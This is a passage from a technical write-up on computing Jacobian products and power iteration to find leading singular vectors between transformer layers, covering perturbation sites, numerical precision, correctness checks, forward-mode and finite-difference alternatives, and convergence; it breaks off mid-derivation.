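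Reuse should add little to peak memory, since the published loop also holds both graphs when step 3 begins. However, the memory stays occupied until the last round, and the amount grows with the length of the prompt. *JLence*, a project that reproduces the Jacobian lens, ran into this problem on a Mac with 64 GB of memory. The lens, a method from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), averages Jacobians over many prompts and uses the average to translate a layer's activations into tokens. *JLence* keeps the forward graph through $d$ backward passes, one for each row of the matrix. For Gemma-2-9b, whose weights alone take about 34 GB, the *JLence* instructions recommend limiting the text to about 128 tokens to avoid running out of memory.

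### Which token positions to perturb and read

The line `out + delta` adds the same vector at every token position. To see which matrix this produces, let $J_{t,s}$ be the $d \times d$ block that gives the response at target position $t$ to a change at source position $s$ alone. With a shared perturbation, the blocks for each target position add up, and those with $s > t$ are zero:

$$J_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} J_{t,s}, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} J_1 \\ \vdots \\ J_T \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^{\mathsf T}u = \sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{t=s}^{T} J_{t,s}^{\mathsf T}\,u_t.$$

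These sums require no extra code, because the addition copies $\delta$ to $T$ positions and the backward pass adds up the gradients of the copies. If only one source position $s$ is being analysed, the hook adds $\delta$ only there, and $J$ then consists of the blocks $J_{t,s}$ for that $s$.

The effects of different source positions can cancel. If two tokens have one activation each, with $J_{1,1} = 1$, $J_{2,1} = -1$ and $J_{2,2} = 1$, then a unit step at the first token alone changes the target by $(1, -1)$, and a unit step at the second token alone changes it by $(0, 1)$. The same step at both tokens changes the target by $(1, 0)$, so the second target position does not change. A direction can therefore have a large singular value at one position and a small one when the program adds it at every position.

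The choice between perturbing every position and perturbing only one should depend on how the vector will be used. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* introduced MELBO, which trains a steering vector to change a later layer's activations as much as possible. MELBO adds the same vector at every position, so a perturbation shared across positions is the right counterpart. Perturbing one position measures something narrower, such as how the model responds to a change in its representation of one name.

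Replacing `F` with `F[:, -1]` restricts the target to the last position. The dummy then has shape $(1, d)$, and the matrix is $J_T$. The model predicts the next token from this position, so the restriction leaves out changes at earlier positions that may never affect the prediction. MELBO measures the change at all positions by default, but some of its experiments use only the last few, where the chat format marks the start of the assistant's reply.

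Summing over target positions gives another matrix. According to *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis*, the Jacobian lens code computes row $i$ by putting a 1 at coordinate $i$ of every valid target position and running one backward pass. This gives a row of $\sum_t J_t$. Changes at different target positions can cancel in this sum, whereas their squared lengths add in the stacked $J$. In the example, the step at the first token produces a response of length $\sqrt2$ in the stack and zero in the sum, so code written for the lens will not in general give the singular vectors of the stacked matrix.

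The first few positions of a text can strongly affect an averaged Jacobian. When *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* left out the first 16 positions, the typical rank of the model's own next token at early layers improved from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. These figures measure how well the lens reads out tokens, not how much the singular vectors would change, but they are a good reason to record which positions went into $J$.

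### MLP outputs or the residual stream

Ayyub perturbs the output of the source layer's feed-forward part (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which is often equivalent to perturbing the residual stream. Qwen3 adds the MLP output directly to the stream, so adding $\delta$ to the output also adds it to the stream. Gemma 2 normalises the MLP output first, so a hook on the MLP module adds $\delta$ before the normalisation, which changes the Jacobian.

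The two sites differ at the target in every model, because only the residual stream includes the direct path. Suppose the layers in between respond to $\delta$ by adding $A\delta$ to the stream, with $A = \mathrm{diag}(-1.5,\, 1)$. The first coordinate then causes the larger response from the layers, 1.5 against 1. The stream also carries $\delta$ itself, so its Jacobian is $I + A = \mathrm{diag}(-0.5,\, 2)$, and there the second coordinate has the larger effect.

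*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* shows how much of a real Jacobian the direct path can account for. The project multiplied the transposed Jacobians of different training checkpoints by the same random vectors. The results for a randomly initialised model and the fully trained one had a cosine similarity of 0.509. Subtracting the identity, which is the direct path's contribution, reduced the similarity to 0.008.

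The same subtraction works for a shared perturbation. The program subtracts $v$ from $Jv$ at every target position, then subtracts the sum of the incoming vectors over positions from the result of the following VJP. This leaves the combined response of all the layers between source and target, whereas Ayyub's choice measures the response of the target layer's MLP alone.

"Layer 20" is ambiguous because it can mean the stream entering block 20 or the stream leaving it. The Olmo project at first used the wrong one and got the neighbouring layer's Jacobian. That Jacobian had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a published lens, high enough for the error to look like noise. The Olmo project also takes the second-to-last block as the final target, while *DAPO Math Jacobian matrices* takes the last block by default, although both follow Anthropic's reference code.

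### Weights, dropout and precision

Freezing the weights with `requires_grad_(False)` reduces memory use without changing the result. The gradient still reaches $\delta$, with the weights treated as constants in every product. If the weights required gradients, PyTorch would also record the layers before the source, and each linear layer would store its input to compute a possible weight gradient.

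Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, affects the result because each forward run draws a new random pattern and so has a different Jacobian. A loop that reruns the model every round would multiply by a different matrix each time and might never converge. A loop that reuses one graph would converge, but to the singular vector of the Jacobian for one arbitrary dropout pattern. Calling `model.eval()` turns dropout off.

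32-bit floating point is a sensible default. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds each number to within about 0.4%, and these errors accumulate over the layers of two or three passes. *JLence* runs its models entirely in 32-bit and computes attention as a series of ordinary operations instead of one fused routine. *DAPO Math Jacobian matrices* keeps its running sums in 32-bit and converts only the final averages to bfloat16. The other 16-bit format, float16, can also overflow, because $J^{\mathsf T}J$ squares the singular values. If $\sigma_1$ is 300, $J^{\mathsf T}Jv_1$ has length 90,000, which exceeds the largest finite float16 number, 65,504. If the model has to run in 16-bit, $v$ and its norm can still stay in 32-bit.

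### Checking the product

A bug in this code rarely causes a crash, since almost any matrix has a top singular vector and the loop will find it. One cheap test uses the adjoint identity,

$$u\cdot(Jv) = (J^{\mathsf T}u)\cdot v,$$

which holds for any $u$ and $v$. In the two-by-two example with $u = (7, -5)$ and $v = (1, -1)$, the left side is $7 \cdot 1 - 5 \cdot 4 = -13$ and the right side is $1 \cdot 1 - 14 \cdot 1 = -13$. In the model, one draws both vectors at random, computes $Jv$ with step 3 and $J^{\mathsf T}u$ with the call from step 4, and compares. A zero $u$ would make both sides zero and test nothing. Two random vectors in a large space are nearly at right angles, so the dot products can be tiny, and it is better to divide the difference by $\|u\|\,\|Jv\|$ than by either side.

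With $u = Jv$, the identity becomes $v\cdot(J^{\mathsf T}Jv) = \|Jv\|^2$, which the loop can check in every round with almost no extra computation. In the example, both sides are 17. A mismatch suggests a missing `detach()`, active dropout or a nonlinear gradient hook. This check cannot detect a doubled gradient or a hook on the wrong layer, because both products then come from the same wrong matrix.

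A finite-difference comparison tests $Jv$ against the network's actual behaviour:

$$Jv \approx \frac{F(\varepsilon v) - F(-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

The finite-difference check needs two forward runs and no gradients, but its accuracy depends on the step size $\varepsilon$. With a large step, the network's curvature affects the answer. With a small one, the two outputs agree in most of their digits, so subtracting them leaves mainly rounding error. *JLence* found errors of 0.5% to 2.1% on four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On Gemma-2-9b, a step of 0.1 gave an error of 0.5%, a step of 0.01 gave 7%, and a step of 0.001 gave 33%. An error that grows as the step shrinks comes from rounding, so it is not evidence against the automatic derivative. The comparison is much more precise in 64-bit arithmetic, where the GPT-2 replication reports a maximum relative error of $8.4 \times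 10^{-7}$.

*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) replaces double backward with a finite difference. For Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image generator, it approximates $Jv$ with a central difference and passes the result to an ordinary VJP. Any error in the difference carries over into $J^{\mathsf T}Jv$.

If the finite-difference runs use the same hooks as the gradient code, they won't reveal that the hooks are on the wrong layer. The Olmo project therefore also set the source and target to the same point in the residual stream, where $J$ has to be the identity. With a shared perturbation and all $T$ positions read, $Jv$ should be a copy of $v$ at every position and $J^{\mathsf T}Jv$ should equal $Tv$. The project also confirmed that activations at each target position had zero gradient with respect to later source positions.

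A broken connection between $\delta$ and $F$ can look like a Jacobian of zeros. By default, `torch.autograd.grad` raises an error if the output does not depend on the input, but the helper functions in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.autograd.functional* can fill in zeros, depending on their settings. *JLence* avoids PyTorch's batched Jacobian functions on Apple hardware because of a reported bug that returns zeros without warning. A finite-difference check would expose that bug.

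The most complete test is to compute all of $J$ on a small model. For a randomly initialised transformer with $d = 8$ and a four-token prompt, $J$ has 32 rows and 8 columns. Applying the VJP to each of the 32 target basis vectors gives its rows, and applying step 3 to each of the 8 source basis vectors gives its columns. In 64-bit arithmetic, the two resulting matrices should agree almost to the last digit, and so should `J.T @ (J @ v)` and the output of step 4. A standard singular value decomposition of $J$ gives the $v_1$ that the loop should reach, up to sign.

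## Cost, memory and unsupported operations, compared with forward mode and finite differences

Ayyub's loop takes one forward and three backward passes to compute $J^{\mathsf T}Jv$, and a loop that reuses its graphs takes two backward passes. Forward-mode differentiation, a Hessian-vector product and finite differences can produce the same vector. The best choice depends mostly on prompt length and on whether PyTorch can differentiate the model's attention code twice.

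### What a backward pass costs when the weights are frozen

In a linear layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, a forward pass takes $n^2$ multiplications per token. During training, the backward pass computes one gradient for the layer's input and one for its weights. Each takes another $n^2$ multiplications, so people usually count a training backward pass as two forward passes. With frozen weights, the backward pass computes only the input gradient and takes about as much compute as a forward pass. The second backward pass of the double-backward method multiplies by the weight matrix $W$ instead of $W^{\mathsf T}$, which also takes $n^2$ multiplications.

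Attention does not follow this rule, because its backward pass needs at least twice as many matrix products as its forward pass. The extra work hardly matters for short prompts, because each layer of Qwen3-14B has about 330 million weights, while comparing one token with 100 others and averaging their values takes about a million multiplications.

Derivatives only involve the layers between the source and the target. With the source at layer 7 and the target at layer 32, as in Ayyub's experiments on Qwen3-14B, a backward pass covers 25 of the model's 40 layers and takes about 60% as much arithmetic as a full forward pass. In the counts below, one unit is the arithmetic of a forward pass through these 25 layers. The published loop takes four units per product, or slightly more if it also reruns the layers outside this range. Reusing the graphs reduces this to two units per product, after two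 units of setup.

*Power Steering* gives a figure of about 15 passes per layer pair, which allows three passes per product, but the loop runs four. The paper's only timing is for a complete map of Qwen3-8B, which took about 30 minutes for one prompt on eight A100 GPUs. That time included computing 12 singular vectors per layer pair and measuring how much each one changed the model's predictions. If the map covered all 630 pairs of the model's 36 layers, each pair took about 23 GPU-seconds on average.

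### What the second graph adds to memory

A frozen linear layer adds almost no memory to the forward graph, because its derivative needs only $W$, which is already in memory. By a rough count, the forward graph for Qwen3-14B stores 100,000 numbers per token per layer. In 32-bit precision, that is about 1 GB for 100 tokens and 25 layers, compared with nearly 60 GB for the weights.

Recording the first backward pass adds a second set of values of roughly the same size. In the step $p = \phi'(h)\odot u$, PyTorch saves $\phi'(h)$, which the JVP uses. It also saves the incoming vector $u$, which the JVP never uses, because $\phi'(h)$ depends on $\delta$ and the gradient with respect to $\delta$ might be needed later. If the dummy is all zeros, much of the extra memory therefore holds zeros.

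### A forward-mode JVP followed by a VJP

In its documentation, PyTorch recommends `torch.func.jvp` or the lower-level forward-mode interface over double backward. The program attaches $v$ to $\delta$ as a tangent before the forward run. With the hooks from the four-step loop, the lower-level interface looks like this:

```python
import torch.autograd.forward_ad as fwAD

leaf = delta                                    # F was computed from this
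with torch.no_grad(), fwAD.dual_level():
    delta = fwAD.make_dual(torch.zeros(d), v)   # the source hook now adds this
    model(prompt)
    jv = fwAD.unpack_dual(saved["F"]).tangent
jtjv, = grad(F, leaf, grad_outputs=jv, retain_graph=True)
```

*Model-Aware Regularization for Deep Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (Amjad, Lyu and Rodrigues, 2020) alternates JVPs and VJPs in this way to estimate the largest singular value of an image-reconstruction network's Jacobian. The last line of its algorithm, as printed, divides the length of $Jv$ by the length of $J^{\mathsf T}Jv$. This ratio converges to $1/\sigma_1$, so it must be inverted to give $\sigma_1$.

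By JAX's count, each operation takes one unit of work to evaluate the function, one to find its derivative and one to apply the derivative to the tangent. A frozen linear layer doesn't need the second unit, since its derivative is $W$. A forward-mode JVP through a transformer therefore takes about two units, and the VJP that follows adds one more, so the whole product takes about three.

One of these units is a repeat of the forward run. The forum thread *Is there any way to compute multiple jvps without repeatly computing function* demonstrates this with an operation that prints a line whenever it runs. Five VJPs at the same point ran the function once, while five calls to `torch.func.jvp` ran it five times. One reply says that evaluating the function is typically a modest part of the computation, but with frozen linear layers it is about half.

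PyTorch's advice is sound for a single JVP, because double backward needs a forward run, a recorded VJP and a second backward pass, or three units against forward mode's two. Power iteration needs many JVPs at the same point, so double backward can reuse its graphs, and each JVP then takes only one unit. Townsend's remark that double backward is less efficient in Autograd also applies to single JVPs, since that library records the function again each time.

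There is little timing evidence on this. JAX's *The Autodiff Cookbook* times Hessian-vector products of a small function of a 30-by-40 matrix. Forward mode applied to a backward pass took 3.1 ms, and two backward passes took 11.5 ms with a standard deviation of 5.8 ms. The Cookbook doesn't name the hardware, and overhead probably accounts for most of the time in such a small calculation, so the ratio may not hold for a language model.

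Forward mode's clearer advantage is that it uses less memory, because the code above keeps the forward graph for the VJP but doesn't build a second graph. A reply in *Forward Mode AD with multiple tangents for each primal* suggests using `torch.vmap` to process several tangents in one run. Successive rounds of power iteration must still run in sequence, because each round depends on the result of the previous one, but `torch.vmap` can process several vectors within a round.

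Interfaces that linearise the function once avoid repeating the forward run. JAX's `jax.linearize(f, x)` runs the function, saves the coefficients of its derivative at $x$ and returns a function that computes $Jv$ for any $v$. The saved coefficients use memory proportional to the size of the computation, as in reverse mode. PyTorch's `torch.func.linearize` does the same, although it evaluates the function twice during setup. Each product then takes two units of computation, one for the linearised JVP and one for the VJP, the same as double backward with reused graphs. The two methods also store much the same data, since the recorded first backward pass is a list of saved coefficients.

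### The Hessian of the squared change

The squared size of the change at the target leads to the same product. Define

$$E(\delta) = \tfrac12\,\|F(\delta) - F(0)\|^2,$$

with $F(0)$ held constant. Writing $J(\delta)$ for the Jacobian at $\delta$, the gradient is

$$\nabla E(\delta) = J(\delta)^{\mathsf T}\big(F(\delta) - F(0)\big).$$

Both factors depend on $\delta$, so the product rule gives two terms for the Hessian:

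$$\nabla^2E(\delta) = J(\delta)^{\mathsf T}J(\delta) + \sum_k \big(F_k(\delta) - F_k(0)\big)\,\nabla^2F_k(\delta).$$

At $\delta = 0$ the differences in the sum are all zero, and the Hessian is exactly $J^{\mathsf T}J$. Its product with $v$ is the vector that power iteration needs:

```python
E = 0.5 * ((F - F.detach()) ** 2).sum()
g, = grad(E, delta, create_graph=True)                      # zeros
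jtjv, = grad(g, delta, grad_outputs=v, retain_graph=True)   # J^T J v
```

The second call works even though the gradient `g` is zero, because the derivative of `g` is nonzero. A zero dummy works for the same reason. Without `detach()`, $E$ is zero for every $\delta$, so the result is also zero.

The difference $F(\delta) - F(0)$ replaces the dummy vector, and its value now affects the result. The second call differentiates with respect to $\delta$ instead of $u$, so it includes the second derivatives that double backward avoids. In the two-by-two example with $v = (1, -1)$, the Hessian-vector product at $\delta = 0$ is $(19, 2)$, which equals $J^{\mathsf T}Jv$. At $\delta = (0.1, 0)$, $J^{\mathsf T}Jv$ is $(20.34, 1.89)$, while the Hessian-vector product is $(20.86, 2.19)$. The curvature term adds the extra $(0.52, 0.30)$.

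When graphs are reused, the Hessian route takes about as much computation as double backward, and its code is shorter. The second call goes through the recorded graph to compute $Jv$ and then through the forward graph to compute $J^{\mathsf T}Jv$, which combines steps 3 and 4. It also evaluates the second-derivative terms and multiplies them by zero. This wastes some arithmetic and gives NaN if a second derivative is infinite, as for a square root at zero.

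### A finite difference of gradients

Dividing the gradient of $E$ at a small step $\delta = \varepsilon v$ by $\varepsilon$ gives an approximation that needs no second derivative:

$$\frac{\nabla E(\varepsilon v)}{\varepsilon} = J(\varepsilon v)^{\mathsf T}\,\frac{F(\varepsilon v) - F(0)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Each product takes one forward and one backward pass, and the program computes $F(0)$ once at the start. The forward graph cannot be reused, because every new $v$ moves the point at which the model runs. Expanding both factors in powers of $\varepsilon$ gives

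$$\frac{\nabla E(\varepsilon v)}{\varepsilon} = J^{\mathsf T}Jv + \varepsilon\Big(\tfrac12 J^{\mathsf T}q + \sum_k (Jv)_k\,\nabla^2F_k\,v\Big) + O(\varepsilon^2), \qquad q_k = v^{\mathsf T}\nabla^2F_k\,v.$$

The truncation error therefore grows in proportion to the step. In the two-by-two example, the exact result is $(19, 2)$, while $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gives $(19.08, 1.99)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives $(19.83, 1.89)$.

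Averaging the results for $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$, with each gradient divided by its own step, removes the error term proportional to $\varepsilon$. This central version takes twice as much computation, and its truncation error grows with $\varepsilon^2$.

Rounding error behaves in the opposite way. If the program computes $F$ with relative error $\eta$, the difference $F(\varepsilon v) - F(0)$ has an error of about $\eta\|F\|$, and dividing by $\varepsilon$ magnifies it. Relative to $Jv$, the rounding error is

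$$\frac{\eta\,\|F\|}{\varepsilon\,\|Jv\|}.$$

A logistic regression with three weights and a bias in JAX's Cookbook shows this effect in 32-bit arithmetic. The finite-difference check compares losses at two points $10^{-4}$ apart, and the estimated derivatives differ from the exact ones by 0.14% and 0.27%. Near the loss of 2.97, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ apart, so an error of one spacing becomes 0.0024 after dividing by $10^{-4}$. That is enough to explain most of the discrepancy, and a larger step would have been more accurate.

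The step for a network can be written as $\varepsilon = \rho\|a\|$, where $\|a\|$ is the typical length of the source activations. If a relative change of $\rho$ at the source causes a relative change of about $\rho$ at the target, and the Jacobian changes substantially over a distance of about $\|a\|$, then the total relative error of the one-sided difference is roughly $\rho + \eta/\rho$, which is smallest at $\rho = \sqrt\eta$. For the central difference, the error is roughly $\rho^2 + \eta/\rho$, which is smallest at $\rho = (\eta/2)^{1/3}$. The table gives the resulting steps when $\eta$ is the rounding error of a single operation.

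| Format | $\eta$ | Best one-sided step | Error | Best central step | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ | $0.0002\,\|a\|$ | 0.05% | $0.003\,\|a\|$ | 0.003% |
| float16 | 0.0005 | $0.02\,\|a\|$ | 4% | $0.06\,\|a\|$ | 1% |
| bfloat16 | 0.004 | $0.06\,\|a\|$ | 12% | $0.12\,\|a\|$ | 5% |

These error estimates are too low, because rounding errors accumulate over many layers. In 32-bit, a more realistic starting step is between a thousandth and a hundredth of $\|a\|$. The step can then be tuned by trying a few sizes, each about three times the last, and choosing one in the range where the result barely changes. Ayyub found that MLP outputs in Qwen3-8B had lengths of 5 to 15 in early layers and 100 to 700 in late ones, so $\varepsilon$ has to change with the layer.

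In bfloat16, rounding may erase the perturbation before it reaches the first layer, because adding a number smaller than about 0.2% of an activation leaves that activation unchanged. The range of usable perturbation sizes is then so narrow that finite differences are a poor choice unless the model can run in 32-bit precision.

The mixed version from the Stable Diffusion study approximates only $Jv$. All its VJPs are evaluated at $\delta = 0$, so they can share one forward graph.

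### Operations that lack a derivative rule

In *Computing Jacobian Vector Product (jvp) using nn.DataParallel*, the second backward pass failed because synchronised batch normalisation lacked a rule for it. This rarely matters for language models, because the layer, which shares statistics between GPUs during training, is common mainly in image networks. In evaluation mode, PyTorch uses ordinary batch normalisation instead, so the error should not occur.

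Fused attention is the larger obstacle for language models. Ordinary attention writes out a $T \times T$ matrix of attention weights for each head. FlashAttention and other fused GPU kernels process this matrix in small tiles and never store all of it. PyTorch has a backward kernel for them but no derivative of that kernel, so the second backward pass stops with an error. The forum thread *RuntimeError* reports the error for FlashAttention in a GPT model. *2nd derivative for attn is not working* reports it for PyTorch's memory-efficient kernel in version 2.1.0, with code that had worked in 1.13.0. In September 2026, *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) reported that none of the accelerated backends of PyTorch's attention function yet supported double backward.

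The usual fallback is the unfused backend, which PyTorch calls `MATH`:

```python
from torch.nn.attention import SDPBackend, sdpa_kernel

with sdpa_kernel(SDPBackend.MATH):
    model(prompt)
```

The setting must be active during the forward pass, because PyTorch chooses the backward rules then. It doesn't affect a model that calls a separate FlashAttention package, so such a model needs its own option for unfused attention.

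Unfused attention needs little memory for short prompts but a great deal for long ones. Qwen3-14B has 40 heads, so one copy of the attention weights for 100 tokens takes 1.6 MB per layer in 32-bit precision, or 40 MB for 25 layers. For 4,096 tokens, it takes 2.7 GB per layer, or 67 GB for 25 layers, and differentiating twice requires several matrices of this size.

Givans and colleagues wrote a kernel that computes the second backward pass in tiles. They measured complete second-order training steps on an Nvidia B300 GPU, with one sequence of 4,096 tokens in bfloat16. Compared with the unfused backend, their kernel cut time from 653 to 247 ms and memory from 152.5 to 39.8 GiB for Llama 3.2 1B. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it cut time from 569 to 365 ms and memory from 128.6 to 59.9 GiB. These steps also compute derivatives with respect to the weights, so $J^{\mathsf T}Jv$ with frozen weights should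 need less. On an 80 GB A100, for a single attention layer with 12 heads and a batch of four, the unfused backend ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens, while the kernel reached 262,144. The kernel supports only bfloat16 for models in which several heads share keys and values, including the Qwen3 family.

A JVP needs only part of what this kernel computes. Let $Q$, $K$ and $V$ be the queries, keys and values of one head with dimension $d_h$, let $P$ be the attention weights and $O = PV$ the output, and let dots mark rates of change along $v$. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026), which trains with forward-mode derivatives, gives the JVP of attention as

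$$\dot S = \frac{\dot QK^{\mathsf T} + Q\dot K^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\dot S_{ij}, \qquad \dot O = P\dot V + (P\odot\dot S)V - a\odot O.$$

The second backward pass in Givans and colleagues has four outputs. One is the gradient with respect to the dummy vector that entered the first backward pass. This gradient is the same formula in different notation, and it does not depend on the dummy vector, which is also true everywhere else. The other three outputs, the gradients with respect to $Q$, $K$ and $V$, do depend on it, but only the Hessian computation uses them.

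Forward mode needs a different set of rules, which also has gaps. PyTorch's *Forward-mode Automatic Differentiation (Beta)* describes operator coverage as incomplete, and custom operations need their own forward-mode rules. The unfused attention backend has such a rule, and *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) found this backend sufficient for training image generators. For longer sequences, several groups have written their own fused kernels. The kernel in *Channel Match* (2026) uses memory proportional to the number of tokens and handles 30,000 tokens, where plain `torch.func.jvp` ran out of memory.

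Finite differences need only ordinary backward passes, so they work with fused attention as it is, but the fused backward pass can be inaccurate in 16-bit precision. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) compared attention backends on eight sets of inputs captured from training, using an H200 GPU and a 64-bit reference. The fused kernels' gradients for the queries had a median relative error of about 2.2, so the error was more than twice as large as the gradient. For unfused attention, it was 0.003 to 0.004. The study is about gradients that blow up late in training, so its inputs are probably harder than typical ones. Even so, it is worth checking a fused bfloat16 VJP against the unfused version before relying on it for singular vectors.

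### Gradient checkpointing and models split across GPUs

Gradient checkpointing stores activations only at block boundaries and reruns each block when the backward pass reaches it. For an ordinary VJP, this saves most of the activation memory but adds one more forward pass. It helps double backward much less, because the recorded first pass keeps the recomputed values in the second graph, where step 3 needs them for every layer. Most of the memory saved during the forward run is therefore used again in step 2. Checkpointing also requires `use_reentrant=False`, since PyTorch's older form of checkpointing does not work with `torch.autograd.grad`.

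Forward mode works better with checkpointing, because the JVP stores no activations and the VJP is an ordinary one. The difficulty is software support, particularly for models whose weights are split across several GPUs, which PyTorch does with Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP). *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency* (2025) rewrote each layer to accept and return tangents because `torch.func.jvp` did not support FSDP modules. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* uses a simpler method that works with both FSDP and checkpointing, applying `torch.func.jvp` inside each top-level submodule instead of around the whole model.

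### The four routes side by side

The table assumes frozen weights and lists the compute each product needs after setup. A forward pass that carries tangents does about twice the arithmetic of an ordinary one.

| Route | Passes per product | Extra memory | Exactness | Operator requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double backward, then VJP | 2 backward with reused graphs; 1 forward and 3 backward in the published loop | Forward graph and recorded backward pass | Exact up to rounding, for any finite dummy | A derivative for every backward operation; unfused attention in standard PyTorch |
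| Forward-mode JVP, then VJP | 1 forward with tangents and 1 backward; 1 linearised JVP and 1 backward with a linearise-once interface | Forward graph; saved coefficients as well if linearised | Exact up to rounding | Forward-mode and backward rules; unfused attention or a custom kernel |
| Hessian-vector product of $E$ | 1 call through both graphs, about 2 backward passes of work | Forward graph and recorded backward pass | Exact up to rounding at $\delta = 0$ only | As for double backward, with finite second derivatives |
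| Gradient of $E$ at $\varepsilon v$, divided by $\varepsilon$ | 1 forward and 1 backward; twice that for the central version | Forward graph, rebuilt for each product | Approximate, with truncation error proportional to $\varepsilon$ ($\varepsilon^2$ if central) and rounding error to $1/\varepsilon$ | Ordinary backward rules; fused attention works |

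## Power iteration for one singular vector and for several

The time needed to find $v_1$ is the time for one product $J^{\mathsf T}Jv$ multiplied by the number of rounds, which depends on how much larger $\sigma_1$ is than the other singular values. If $\sigma_1$ is twice $\sigma_2$, seven rounds are usually enough. If the two differ by 1%, power iteration may need hundreds.

### How the starting vector turns towards the leading one

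Write the starting vector in terms of the right singular vectors, $v^{(0)} = \sum_i c_i v_i$. Each multiplication by $J^{\mathsf T}J$ multiplies the coefficient of $v_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$, so after $q$ rounds

$$(J^{\mathsf T}J)^q v^{(0)} = c_1\sigma_1^{2q}\left[v_1 + \sum_{i\ge 2}\frac{c_i}{c_1}\left(\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right)^{2q} v_i\right].$$

Normalising changes the length of the vector and leaves its direction alone. Relative to the $v_1$ component, every other component shrinks by a factor of $(\sigma_i/\sigma_1)^2$ per round, which is at most $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$. If $\theta_q$ is the angle between the vector after $q$ rounds and the line through $v_1$, then

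$$\tan\theta_q \le \left(\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\right)^{2q}\tan\theta_0.$$

Lengths and angles here are the ordinary Euclidean ones, although Khrulkov and Oseledets also used a version of the iteration for other norms.

The two-by-two example from the derivation has

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^{\mathsf T}J = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 6 \\ 6 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $J^{\mathsf T}J$ are 26.593 and 2.407, so $\sigma_1 \approx 5.157$ and $\sigma_2 \approx 1.551$. The second component of $v_1$ is 0.266 times the first. Multiplying $(1, -1)$ by $J^{\mathsf T}J$ gives $(19, 2)$, and multiplying again gives a vector proportional to $(487, 122)$.

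| Round | Second component divided by first | Angle to $v_1$ (radians) | $\lVert Jv\rVert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.05 | 2.915 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.155 | 5.101 |
| 2 | 0.251 | 0.0141 | 5.1564 |
| 3 | 0.264 | 0.0013 | 5.1569 |

Here $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$ is about 0.09, so after the first round each angle is about one eleventh of the previous one.

The corresponding left singular vector at the target, $u_1 = Jv_1/\sigma_1$ with $\sigma_1 = \|Jv_1\|$, is slightly more accurate than $v_1$, because applying $J$ shrinks the unwanted components by another factor of $\sigma_i/\sigma_1$. After two rounds, the example gives $u_1 \approx (0.659, 0.752)$, which is 0.004 radians from the exact $(0.662, 0.750)$.

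### How many rounds a random start needs

If $c_1$ were zero, power iteration in exact arithmetic would never produce $v_1$. A random start avoids this. Tropp and Webber (2023), in *Randomized algorithms for low-rank matrix approximation*, draw every entry of the starting vector from a standard normal distribution. The vector's distribution is the same in every orthonormal basis, so the coefficients $c_i$ are also independent standard normal numbers. They all have similar sizes, and with probability one none of them is zero.

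In the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen3-14B, $v_1$ therefore accounts for a tiny part of the start. The typical value of $\tan\theta_0$ is about $\sqrt{5119} \approx 72$, an angle of 89.2 degrees. To get within 0.01 radians, the iteration needs

$$q \ge \frac{\ln(72/0.01)}{2\ln(\sigma_1/\sigma_2)}$$

rounds. That is 7 rounds for $\sigma_2/\sigma_1 = 0.5$, 43 for 0.9 and 442 for 0.99.

These counts assume that all 5,119 other singular values are as large as $\sigma_2$. If only $\sigma_2$ is that large and the rest are negligible, the counts drop to 4, 22 and 230. The random start has a smaller effect. In about 8% of starts, $c_1$ is less than a tenth of its standard deviation, which adds at least about 2 rounds when the ratio is 0.5 and at least about 11 when it is 0.9.

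An iterative calculation can start from the solution to a similar problem. Lowell and Kastner (2024), in *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment*, tracked the leading eigenvectors of a loss Hessian through training. The eigenvectors changed slowly, so starting from the previous ones reduced each calculation to one to three iterations.

The same shortcut should help with a map of all layer pairs. For source layer 14 in Qwen3-8B, Ayyub found a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the leading vectors for target layers 19 and 27. A start that close would need about 16 rounds instead of 43 for a ratio of 0.9, and 3 instead of 7 for a ratio of 0.5. Mixing in a random vector is still worthwhile in case the new $v_1$ is almost at right angles to the old one.

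### When to stop

The estimate of $\sigma_1$ settles before the vector does. For a unit vector $v$ at an angle $\theta$ to $v_1$,

$$\sigma_1^2 - \|Jv\|^2 = \sum_{i\ge2}(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_i^2)\,c_i^2 \le \sigma_1^2\sin^2\theta.$$

The error in $\sigma_1$ is therefore on the order of the angle squared, so an angle of 0.1 radians changes the estimate by at most about 0.5%. In the table, the vector after two rounds is still 0.014 radians away, but $\|Jv\|$ is correct to 0.01%.

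A program that stops when $\|Jv\|$ stops changing can therefore stop too early. Suppose $\sigma_2 = 0.99\,\sigma_1$ and the iteration has reduced $v$ to equal parts of $v_1$ and $v_2$. Then $v is 45 degrees from $v_1$, but $\|Jv\|$ is already $0.9950\,\sigma_1$. One more round raises it to $0.9951\,\sigma_1$, a change of one part in ten thousand. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a tolerance of one part in a thousand for $\sigma_1$ in its ten-iteration runs, and this vector would have met it.

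A better test uses the residual

$$r = J^{\mathsf T}Jv - \sigma^2 v, \qquad \sigma = \|Jv\|,$$

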